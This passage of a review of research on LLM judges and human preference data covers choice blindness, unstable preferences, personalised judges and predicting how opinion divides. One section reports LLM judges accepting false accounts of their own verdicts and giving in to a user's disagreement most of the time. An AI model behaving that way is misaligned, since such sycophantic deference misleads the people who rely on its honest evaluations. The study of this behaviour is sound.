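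But of the 111 unreported swaps where the justification matched one of the responses, 62% matched the response the participant had originally chosen. These participants may have noticed the swap and not reported it, or written from memory without rereading the page. Either way, they could still say something about the response they had preferred. Nine people who had reported no swaps also described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

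People who don't notice a swap may still have had a reason for their first choice. A diner might order soup because they are cold, then fail to notice the mistake and eat the salad they are brought. Wu made the swaps after participants had voted, so the recorded preferences didn't change. The 91% figure measures how often people fail to object to a false record, not how many preference labels are wrong.

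The sample was small, and only 11 people made all 18 reports, so another 50 participants could give a noticeably different rate. The participants also had little reason to care about short answers to other people's questions. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels just 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of their preferences were probably weak. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported swaps more often when they had felt confident in their choice, though the chance of a prize made no clear difference. Someone comparing two answers to their own medical question would probably be harder to fool, but Wu's experiment didn't test that.

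Wu separately tested how mislabelled choices affect a reward model by reversing some of the training labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model needed about 33% for the same effect. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Unreliable labels can therefore do harm that a routine accuracy check would miss, but an evaluator needs another study to estimate how unreliable the labels are.

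### Telling judges that they chose the other response

Wu also tested whether LLM judges would accept a false account of their own verdicts. Fifteen judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared 200 pairs of responses and explained each choice. In the next message of the same conversation, Wu calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

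Nine judges accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Wu then repeated the test with the first answer limited to A or B. Without their earlier reasoning in the conversation, four judges accepted the false statement significantly more often. The largest rise was for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still corrected the statement almost every time, and one became better at correcting it. The abstract's claim that blindness surged "from near-zero to over 50%" therefore describes only DeepSeek-R1.

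Most judges gave in to open disagreement. In this version, the message correctly identified the judge's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Across the 13 judges with valid results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

These results aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because a person had to remember their choice, while a judge could find its original A or B earlier in the conversation. A judge that accepted the false statement may have been deferring to the user, as chatbots are known to do, rather than lacking a stable way to compare the responses. In an ordinary evaluation, nobody argues with the judge after its verdict.

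A more relevant test is to give a judge the same comparison again in a new conversation. In the Rwandan study, a judge's repeated runs agreed closely, but that consistency won't help it match a person whose choices vary.

### Preferences formed during the comparison

Some psychologists think that people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. In 1995 Paul Slovic described people as constructing their preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One piece of evidence is that people sometimes choose A over B when comparing them but give B the higher score when rating each separately. When this happens, an LLM judge could match the person's choice or their scores, but not both.

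Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to the data used to train chatbots. They distinguish between settled preferences, constructed preferences, "non-attitudes" (answers from people who have no opinion but must say something), and mistakes caused by the task itself.

The researchers' examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which some people happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

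The researchers classified 44 such cases, 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts don't measure how common either is, because the researchers included only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The labels also depend on their view of whether the content could support a real preference. The person who rated the greeting may simply have been careless.

A second dataset gives a better idea of how often wording matters. When people rated the harmfulness of two prompts that meant the same thing, their two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Judgments of harm may, however, be more or less stable than preferences between responses.

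Discarding inconsistent raters affects the results. In the same dataset, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent even if they haven't thought about their ratings. But a judge trained only on consistent raters would learn a stricter standard than one trained on all raters.

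### Would the same person choose the same response again?

The most direct way to test whether preferences are stable is to show people the same pair of responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons.

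If we assume each person has a fixed probability of choosing each response, the formula that turned human-human agreement into a range for the ceiling also works for one person's repeated choices. It gives the highest possible accuracy for a judge that knows all those probabilities.

| First preference | Same choice after three days | Estimated ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 59–71% |
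| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 68–80% |

As before, the higher figure applies if people are equally consistent on every pair, and the lower figure applies if they have a settled preference on some pairs and effectively choose at random on the rest.

These figures are rough because only ten people took part, so the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The study also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change, so some of the changes may not have been switches to the other response. The researchers chose pairs in which using the person's stored information substantially changed the response, and other pairs might give different results. A larger study could also reverse the order of the responses the second time, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did for ratings of how similar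 two responses are. That would reveal people who simply prefer whichever response is on the left.

Still, these participants were judging answers to their own questions, and about a third of their choices changed within days. A judge that disagrees with one recorded vote may therefore be wrong about the person, or it may have predicted what they would choose on another day, and a single label isn't enough to tell which. When a preference is this unstable, the judge can only estimate how likely the person is to choose each response, because the person has no fixed choice.

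People may sometimes change their choice for a good reason. The shopper may be in a hurry on Monday but not on Thursday, so they would choose differently even if they knew exactly what they wanted on both days. A judge given this information could predict both choices and exceed the ceiling in the table. More information about the shopper wouldn't help it predict a choice that was close to a coin toss.

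Instability is less of a problem when predicting a population's choices. Suppose 100 people each choose the long necklace response with a probability of 60%. If they choose again the next day, about 48 will change their answer, but the share choosing the long response will stay near 60%. This may partly explain the stable averages Ai and colleagues found in their advertising study, although they caution that these averages don't show how well a human could do on individual choices.

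Averaging works only if the changes in people's answers are unrelated to how the evaluator asks. If people tend to choose the response on the right, as the passers-by did with the stockings, a larger sample will reproduce that bias more precisely. So a population's preference can be stable when people are asked one way but different when they are asked another way, and a judge trained on the first set of answers may fail to predict the second.

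## Does information about the individual rater close the gap?

If a judge goes wrong because it knows nothing about the rater, information about the rater should make it more accurate. So far, describing the rater has helped little, but showing the judge some of the rater's past choices and reasons has helped more. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy by six to ten percentage points this way in its recommended setting, though the judge still got more than four in ten choices wrong.

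### Describing the rater

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave judges a persona, meaning a description of a real person, and asked which of two responses that person would choose. A persona could include demographics, personality traits or the person's own account of themselves. The researchers then compared the judge's answer with what the person had actually said. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-4 did as follows:

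| Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Personal Reddit (posts that reveal facts about their authors) | 94.6% |
| PRISM (preferences between chatbot responses) | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA (opinion survey questions) | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation (reactions to upsetting news) | 59.1% |

The Reddit result is weak evidence about preference, because only one of the two options openly reflected the persona. On the other three datasets, GPT-4 averaged 65%.

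Dong and colleagues blame "persona sparsity", which means that a description often leaves out whatever matters for the choice. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't reveal much about their favourite drink. On 300 survey questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and crowd workers who read the same descriptions were right 63.3% of the time by majority vote. Since people did little better than GPT-4, the problem is probably missing information in the descriptions.

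The researchers also asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's rating passed 80, it was right on about 80% of the survey questions and 90% of the PRISM comparisons. But it was this certain on only 16% of the survey questions and 12% of the comparisons, and its accuracy on the rest was about 60% and 70%, respectively. GPT-3.5's certainty did not predict its accuracy.

It isn't clear that the personas helped much with chatbot responses, even when the judge was right. The researchers repeated the test with only the least important feature of each persona. GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM, calculated from the researchers' counts, was about 73% with either version, so its judgments presumably depended mostly on the responses and little on the persona. On the survey questions, the reduced persona lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, and the number of confident answers fell from 480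 to 10. A persona seems to help more in predicting someone's opinions on public questions than in predicting which chatbot response they would like.

### When a description makes the judge worse

Research on newer models has been no more encouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts on a five-point scale for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. They told each model to answer as a member of a demographic group, such as a Black annotator or a woman with a college degree, and compared its ratings with those of real annotators from that group.

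Twelve of the models had been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. A profile brought five of them closer to the group, moved five further away and left two unchanged, so the average effect was about zero. But profiles tended to move these models closer to White annotators and to men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and from women.

The largest losses were on offensiveness, where telling a judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving about 30% of the judge's predictions one point in the wrong direction on the five-point rating scale.

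The judges exaggerated differences between groups, which suggests they relied on stereotypes. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator, but their profiles raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but their profiles raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Larger models were no better at using profiles.

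This study measured how well judges represent groups, with only about six ratings per text. An individual may differ greatly from their group. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier research in which a rater's own past annotations or values predicted their judgments better than demographics did.

A description based on someone's behaviour may therefore be more useful. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge that read a short profile of a user's listening history with one that read the history itself. Each judge caught 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with the user's interests, so the profile had lost little information relevant to this task. However, spotting a clear mismatch is easier than choosing between two acceptable responses.

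Profiles written by a model can also be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, 21 researchers each chose five papers and checked the profile an LLM wrote from them. They complained of terms that didn't fit their field and claims that were true of only some of the papers. Such errors are easy to miss because few studies ask the person being profiled. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a major 2025 conference, only two tested their systems with real users.

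### Learning from a rater's own choices and reasons

He and colleagues collected much richer information. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. Twenty-one judged which response was more helpful, 21 judged which was less harmful, and ten of the annotators did both. Each person made 100 judgments per task, choosing A, B or neutral, for a total of 4,200 judgments.

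The software logged how the annotators moved the mouse, scrolled, clicked and paused. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their own session and explained each choice aloud.

For each annotator, the researchers set aside 60 judgments as a test and drew examples from the other 40. Each prompt included one, two, four or eight of these examples. The judge then predicted whether the annotator would have a preference between two new responses and, if so, which one they would choose. The researchers ran every combination of four models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of information, 64 settings in all, on every test item.

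The table shows average accuracy for each kind of information. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| What the judge saw about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Choices, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons helped on both tasks, while logs lowered accuracy whether or not the judge also had the reasons. The logs were long lists of individual events such as clicks, from which it is hard to infer someone's standards. He and colleagues suggest that a summary, such as how often someone reread a response, might work better.

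These after-the-fact reasons can be useful even when they are inaccurate. If someone who says they value caution later chooses cautious responses, the judge can use the statement whether or not caution caused the earlier choice.

The recommended setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that included reasons, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Both gains were statistically significant when the researchers tested this setting alone. However, they recommended it after seeing all 64 settings' results on the same test items, so the figures probably overstate the gains slightly. After a correction for testing 64 settings, only three showed a significant gain on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

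Examples from any annotator can teach a judge about the task, but some of the benefit came from knowing the individual. When the researchers used other annotators' examples instead of the individual's own, average accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness.

### Is the judge learning a taste or a habit?

Much of what the judges learned from the examples seems to have been when to choose "neutral". Annotators chose it for 43.9% of the harmlessness pairs and 31.1% of the helpfulness pairs. Without examples, the judges chose it for only about 1.5% and 1.8%, so they got nearly all the neutral pairs wrong.

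The reported accuracies allow a rough calculation of how the examples changed this, averaged over all 64 settings:

| | Harmlessness, no examples | Harmlessness, with examples | Helpfulness, no examples | Helpfulness, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the annotator was neutral | 3% at most | 36% | 6% at most | 24% |
| Correct when the annotator picked a winner | 78% at least | 58% | 69% at least | 63% |

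The examples made the judges much better at recognising neutral choices but worse at naming the winner when there was one. Training had a similar effect in the advertising study by Ai and colleagues, where the judge learned to declare ties.

If the judges mainly learned how often people say "neutral", they may do no better than the simpler method of always predicting each annotator's most frequent label. If someone says "neutral" on 70% of pairs, this method is right 70% of the time, but it ignores the responses and so captures only the annotator's labeling habit, not their taste.

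Averaged over all settings, the judges didn't clearly beat this rule, though with both the responses and the annotator's history they should have beaten it easily. They scored 1.9 points below it on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and the helpfulness lead could be due to chance. The recommended setting scored eight or nine points above the rule's average, but He and colleagues tested only the average of all settings against the rule, so it isn't clear how reliable the recommended setting's lead is.

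The design may have made it harder for the judges to learn annotators' habits. When predicting whether an annotator had a preference, a judge with eight examples normally got four neutral choices and four others, whatever the annotator's real proportions. It couldn't distinguish an annotator who is neutral on 10% of pairs from one who is neutral on 70%. Telling the judge how often each annotator chooses "neutral" might be an easy improvement.

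### When the rater disagrees with everyone else

A judge that modeled individual annotators well should predict when one will disagree with the majority. Excluding pairs where all three annotators gave different labels, annotators disagreed with the majority label on 20.2% of harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of helpfulness judgments. When an annotator disagreed, the judges predicted that annotator's exact label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness.

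The result is only slightly better than chance, since random guessing among three labels would score 33.3%. A judge that always predicted the majority label would score zero here, as He et al. point out.

Cases where both the annotator and the judge departed from the majority give somewhat stronger evidence that the judge used information about the individual. In these cases, they chose the same label 62% of the time on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness, compared with 50% by chance. But a judge that tends to pick a winner rather than call a pair neutral could also produce this agreement. If two annotators call a pair neutral and the third picks the response that looks better to most readers, such a judge would often match the third annotator without using any information about them. Running the judges without examples on the same pairs would show how often this happens.

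Accuracy also varied between people, from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. Annotators who often disagreed with others were harder to predict on both tasks, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. A standard judge already serves these people worst, and they would benefit most from a personalised one.

Nobody knows how much better a judge could do, because these annotators did not judge the same pairs twice. The evidence therefore shows that a judge can recover some of the hidden context, but not what share.

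### Guessing the reasons from the ratings

Reasons take a long time to collect. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators took just under a minute to judge a pair and about five minutes to explain their choice. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to save this time by having a model reconstruct the reasoning behind existing ratings.

The researchers gave a reasoning model the rubric and a text, such as a short story, and had it reason its way to a rating 16 times. They kept only the first attempt whose rating matched the human rater's and used its "thinking trace" as a stand-in for the rater's reasoning. They used these traces to fine-tune small judges and to write more detailed rubrics for large ones.

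Both uses made judges agree more with people on average, as measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation similar to Spearman's. Fine-tuning on traces raised one small judge's average from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone gave 0.191. The new rubrics raised the average for four large judges from 0.316 to 0.361.

The results for short stories were mixed. Fine-tuning raised the small judge's tau for complexity from 0.177 to 0.463, but lowered its tau for engagement, the more subjective quality, from 0.275 to 0.048. The researchers suspect they had too little good data on engagement. The new rubrics did improve the large judges' results on it.

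These gains are not evidence that the traces contain the raters' real reasons, because matching a rating is a weak test. With five possible ratings, a model that picked at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts for 97% of items (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A model that rates sensibly could also match the rating for reasons the rater never had.

Another of the researchers' experiments supports the same conclusion. They showed a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone might arrive at it. Rubrics based on these explanations also improved the judges' agreement with people, and on one chatbot task they did about as well as rubrics based on traces. An explanation can evidently be useful even if it doesn't record how anyone decided.

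The evidence doesn't support Zhang, Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the traces are "high-fidelity proxies for the reasoning paths of human judges". They say that they did not test whether the traces are valid. They also aimed for traces that reproduce a combined rating from several people, and for three of the five datasets they first removed items on which raters strongly disagreed, which leaves out much of what is individual about a preference.

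A trace adds no information about the rater beyond what the rating already revealed. It can help a judge use the text better, as refitting the judge's weights to a dataset can, but it can't recover the rater's private reasons. The researchers suggest that raters could pick the trace closest to their own thinking from several candidates. That would add new information, but people sometimes defend choices they never made, so they might also accept a plausible explanation that isn't theirs.

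### The privacy cost

Personalising a judge means collecting information that people may not want to share. A rater might explain that they preferred the cautious answer about coffee because they have high blood pressure. A judge needs this kind of explanation, but it also puts the rater's health information in the evaluator's records. He et al. obtained consent and kept the audio recordings confidential, and they say any practical use would need consent and human oversight.

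Their interface logs made the predictions worse. The logs took no extra time to collect, but they recorded key presses and selected text as well as mouse movements.

People can also reveal more than they intend. The Reddit dataset that Dong and colleagues used tests whether models can infer facts such as age, sex and income from ordinary posts. For example, someone who mentions watching *Twin Peaks* after school reveals their approximate age. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, a model writing a profile from a set of research papers suggested that their author might not be a native English speaker, because some phrasing was awkward. Nobody had asked it to guess this, and the guess would do little to help decide which report the person would like.

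Users can often disclose only what matters for the task. For example, a shopper can mention being in a hurry without revealing their age, job or past purchases.

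## Can a judge predict how opinion divides instead of naming one winner?

A judge that can't tell which shoppers are in a hurry could still predict that 60 out of 100 will prefer the long response about necklaces. Judges predict these splits poorly without special training. Training on people's individual ratings helps, but predictions about chatbot responses are still rough and apply only to the population that supplied the ratings.

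### Scoring a predicted share

Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and a judge predicts a share of p. An evaluator can compare the prediction with one person's vote using the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. Lower scores are better. Over the whole population, the average is:

average Brier score = (p − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3

The second part, 0.21, comes from people's disagreement, so no prediction can remove it. The first part is zero only when p is 0.7. A prediction of 70% scores 0.21, while 50% scores 0.25 and 100% scores 0.30. A judge that is certain of the right winner does worse here than one that predicts an even split.

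An evaluator can tell which of two judges predicts better on average from one vote on each of many pairs, without knowing how opinion truly divides on any single pair.

A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it predicts 70%, about 70% of votes go to A. This is a useful property but an easy one to achieve. Suppose people split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 50–50 on the other half:

| | Prediction for 90–10 pairs | Prediction for 50–50 pairs | Calibration error | Squared error from the true share |
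|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.0400 |
| Judge 2 | 85% | 55% | 5 points | 0.0025 |

Judge 1 is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all votes go to A, but it can't distinguish a lopsided pair from a divided one. Judge 2 is slightly miscalibrated but much more informative.

"Calibration" often means how well a model's confidence matches how often its answer is correct, which is different from predicting how opinion divides. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with an item on which people split 60–40. A model that names the majority's answer with 100% confidence has no calibration error in this sense, but its confidence doesn't show that 40% of people disagree.

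Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence, divides the model's internal scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Developers usually choose that number to fit the majority labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that the more annotators disagreed, the further the corrected probabilities were from the true share of annotators choosing each label. On ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people often label differently, the probabilities were off by 19 to 25 percentage points. The obvious remedy is to choose the number to fit all the annotators' votes.

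Improving one kind of calibration can worsen the other. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling cut one model's confidence error from 0.193 to 0.079 but moved its predictions further from the annotators' distribution. Temperature scaling improved both measures for two simpler models.

### Can judges predict disagreement without special training?

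Ni and colleagues tested models of five sizes on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. They gave the models the annotators' guidelines and instructed them to consider why people might disagree.

To predict how people would divide, the researchers either asked the model what proportion would choose a label, or asked it for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers. Asking for the proportion came closer to the human split in 92.5% of 120 comparisons, although repeated answers better predicted the majority label. An evaluator who runs a judge many times to estimate how opinion divides is therefore probably using the wrong method.

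One study compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which are trained on problems with a single checkable answer. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the ordinary models did in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped, but asking the ordinary models to reason step by step did, which suggests that the reasoning itself wasn't the problem.

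To look for an explanation, the researchers read 40 items on which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and predicted as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

The test on divisive items has a weakness, though. It includes only items where the minority share was between a third and a half, so a judge that always predicted an even split would be wrong by at most 17 points. On HelpSteer2, ordinary models that reasoned step by step were wrong by 20 points on average and reasoning models by 24, so both did worse than that judge would have.

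A random sample of items is a better test, because the judge has to work out which ones divide people. Ni and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement on such samples. On HelpSteer2, it averaged 0.18 for ordinary models with step-by-step reasoning, and the best of them reached 0.23. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the predicted shares worse in all 15 comparisons on this dataset.

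Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models on thousands of human ratings. On hate speech, the better one reached a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model given no examples. The researchers conclude that human labels are very valuable for predicting disagreement, but their results on the chatbot responses in HelpSteer2 don't support this. There, the small models came within 9 and 11 points of the split on divisive items, but their correlations on the random sample were only 0.003 and 0.020. They had probably learned to predict a value near the middle for nearly every item.

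Some of these correlations may be low because the measure of human disagreement is noisy. Most items had only a few ratings, so even a perfect judge would not have reached a correlation of 1.

Polling a panel of different judges doesn't solve the problem either, because judges share many errors. In the study of Indian languages by Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges' combined scores left about 55% of the variation in people's scores unexplained for task quality, and about 80% for the subjective rubrics. The unexplained variation includes noise in the human scores as well as opinion that the panel doesn't represent.

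### Giving each response a distribution of scores

An ordinary reward model can represent a 60–40 split as a small gap between two scores. But the same gap could mean that most people find one response slightly better, or that some people love it and others hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one.

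In the simpler version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each response. The predicted share is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose the long necklace response has an average of 1 and the short one 0.5. If both have a spread of 0.5, the model predicts that 76% of people will prefer the long one. If opinions of the long response vary more, with a spread of 2, the prediction falls to 60%.

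Training raises the predicted probability of the votes in the data, as with an ordinary reward model, and nobody has to record the hidden context. But you can't determine the spread from votes on one pair, because two narrow distributions with a smaller gap between them would also give 60%. The model has to learn the spread from other comparisons involving similar responses.

A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two opposing camps, which a single bell curve can't.

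Both versions treat a person's scores for A and B as unrelated. Suppose half of people score A at 11 and B at 10, and the other half score A at 1 and B at 0. Everyone prefers A, but drawing the two scores independently from these distributions would put A ahead only 75% of the time. To match the unanimous votes, a model would have to learn different distributions, so the spread it learns doesn't directly measure how much people's scores differ.

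Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread to estimate how much hidden context affects a dataset:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses)

A lower r² means that the visible text explains less of the variation. On HH-RLHF, the simpler version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The model therefore detected the effect of mixing two objectives without being told which objective each label was based on. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since the two versions differ so much on the same data, r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as a literal percentage.

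The spread can also make a chatbot more cautious. Ranking responses by the score at the bottom 1% of each distribution penalises any that some raters might strongly dislike. With the second version, this reduced the share of trick prompts on which the model scored the harmful answer higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

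That kind of caution makes sense when the dissenters object to harm. On a question of taste, the same rule would favour a bland response over one that most people loved and a few couldn't stand.

### Training a judge to state the share

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write the probability that a person would prefer B, optionally after some reasoning. The two training methods used the same total number of labels.

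Supervised fine-tuning used ten votes collected on each of 5,000 pairs. If seven of the ten favoured B, the judge learned to write 0.7. This method needs several votes per pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

For reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The judge wrote a probability p and earned:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 otherwise, and an answer without a readable probability received no reward. This reward is based on the Brier score, so a judge gets the highest average reward by stating the true share of votes for B, even though it is trained only on individual votes. If 70% prefer B, answering 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while answering 1 gets 0.70. A logarithmic reward is also maximized on average by the true share, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. It worked less well, perhaps because it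 made training unstable.

Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes instead of people, judging each pair while playing a randomly chosen persona. The results below cover 1,000 new pairs with ten Gemini votes each. "Error" is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share of those ten votes, and "majority" is how often the judge favoured the same response as most of the votes.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B error | Gemma-2-9B majority | Qwen-2.5-7B error | Qwen-2.5-7B majority |
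|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons and then states a probability | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.157 | 72.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on one vote per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

Reinforcement learning did best, but its mean squared error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Estimating how opinion divides from only ten votes adds noise, which can explain at most 0.025 of that error. Without that noise, the typical miss would still be more than 20 points.

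For Gemma, temperature scaling had a lower error than fine-tuning and a lower calibration error than any of the trained judges. Li and colleagues' claim that their methods beat the simpler corrections on every measure therefore isn't quite right.

The paper recommends collecting one vote on each of many pairs instead of many votes on each of a few. This is plausible because a judge learns more from new pairs than from repeated votes. But the experiment changed both the training method and the number of pairs, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

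Training also reduced position bias. Qwen gave consistent verdicts in both orders on 90% of pairs after reinforcement learning, compared with 50% when the untrained model stated a probability. The training data included every pair in both orders, which probably explains some of the improvement.

The only test against human judgments used PandaLM, where three people had labelled each pair. Li and colleagues reduced the three votes to a majority, so the test didn't measure whether the judge could predict how people divide. The trained Gemma judge matched the majority label 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, were nearly the same at 0.622 and 0.618. JudgeLRM did better, with 78.3% agreement.

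On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the same judge scored 46.6%, between Gemini 1.5 Pro (44.6%) and GPT-4o (50.9%). The researchers conclude that learning shares doesn't harm performance on objective tasks, but they give no score for Gemma before training. They also didn't test a judge on a population it hadn't learned from. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models playing a persona tend to exaggerate differences between groups, so the population Gemini simulated may divide quite differently from a real one.

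### Matching real people's ratings

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) used individual human ratings from 14 benchmarks to learn a small adjustment to a judge's activations at one layer, leaving the judge itself unchanged. The adjustment for each item depends on the activations and the judge's original rating probabilities. The rest of the model then processes the adjusted activations and produces new probabilities for each rating.

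They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the human distribution. It is 0 when the two are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. A judge that predicts 100–0 when people split 70–30 has a distance of 0.34. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, including the strongest of the methods that correct only the judge's output probabilities.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Output correction | Steering |
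|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (consistency of summaries) | 0.772 | 0.209 | 0.159 |
| Scruples (moral judgments of anecdotes) | 0.683 | 0.375 | 0.348 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness of responses) | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.432 |
| HelpSteer3 (preferences between code responses) | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.546 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.565 | 0.377 | 0.352 |

The output correction used only the judge's own rating probabilities for each item, yet it achieved almost nine-tenths of the average improvement from steering. Much of the original error must therefore have come from how the judge used the scale, such as putting nearly all its probability on one rating, rather than from failing to detect what divides people. Results improved much less on the two benchmarks of chatbot responses than on most of the others.

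Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable. HelpSteer2 has so few ratings per response that even a judge that predicted the true shares exactly would often differ from the recorded ones.

Lyu and colleagues also tested NAPHA, which Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues introduced in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (2026). NAPHA uses human rating distributions to correct a judge's output probabilities and accounts for how uncertain the judge was. It lowered the average distance to 0.449, or to 0.396 in a version that used log-probabilities.

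Retraining the judge worked slightly better than steering, with an average distance of 0.338, but changed about 88 times as many parameters. The method comes from *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which trains a judge to reproduce the full distribution of ratings. A few ratings are an unreliable guide to a population, so its preprint, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), also describes training on deliberately distorted versions of the human distributions to keep the judge from depending on their exact values.

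Predicting the distribution made the steered judge better at predicting averages too. Its correlation with people's average scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579. However, the adjustment made some accurate predictions worse. In preliminary tests, an adjustment learned on one benchmark also transferred poorly to others, so a developer who wants to predict opinion on a new quality will probably need new ratings for it.

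### When one person would accept several ratings

These methods treat each person's rating as their one true answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that one rater may consider several ratings reasonable, and calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, "toxic" is a vague word, and a comment may be toxic in one context but not in another.

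Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 50 think only "no" is, and 30 would accept either.

- If they must choose one answer, and half of the 30 choose each, the result is 35 "yes" and 65 "no".
- If they can select every reasonable answer, 50 select "yes" and 80 select "no".

The first result doesn't show that 30 people would accept either answer. It would look the same if 35 people firmly preferred one answer and 65 firmly preferred the other. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these cases unless the instructions say what to choose when several answers seem reasonable.

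This can make a worse judge look better. Imagine running two judges on the comment 100 times each:

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | Forced choice (yes–no) |
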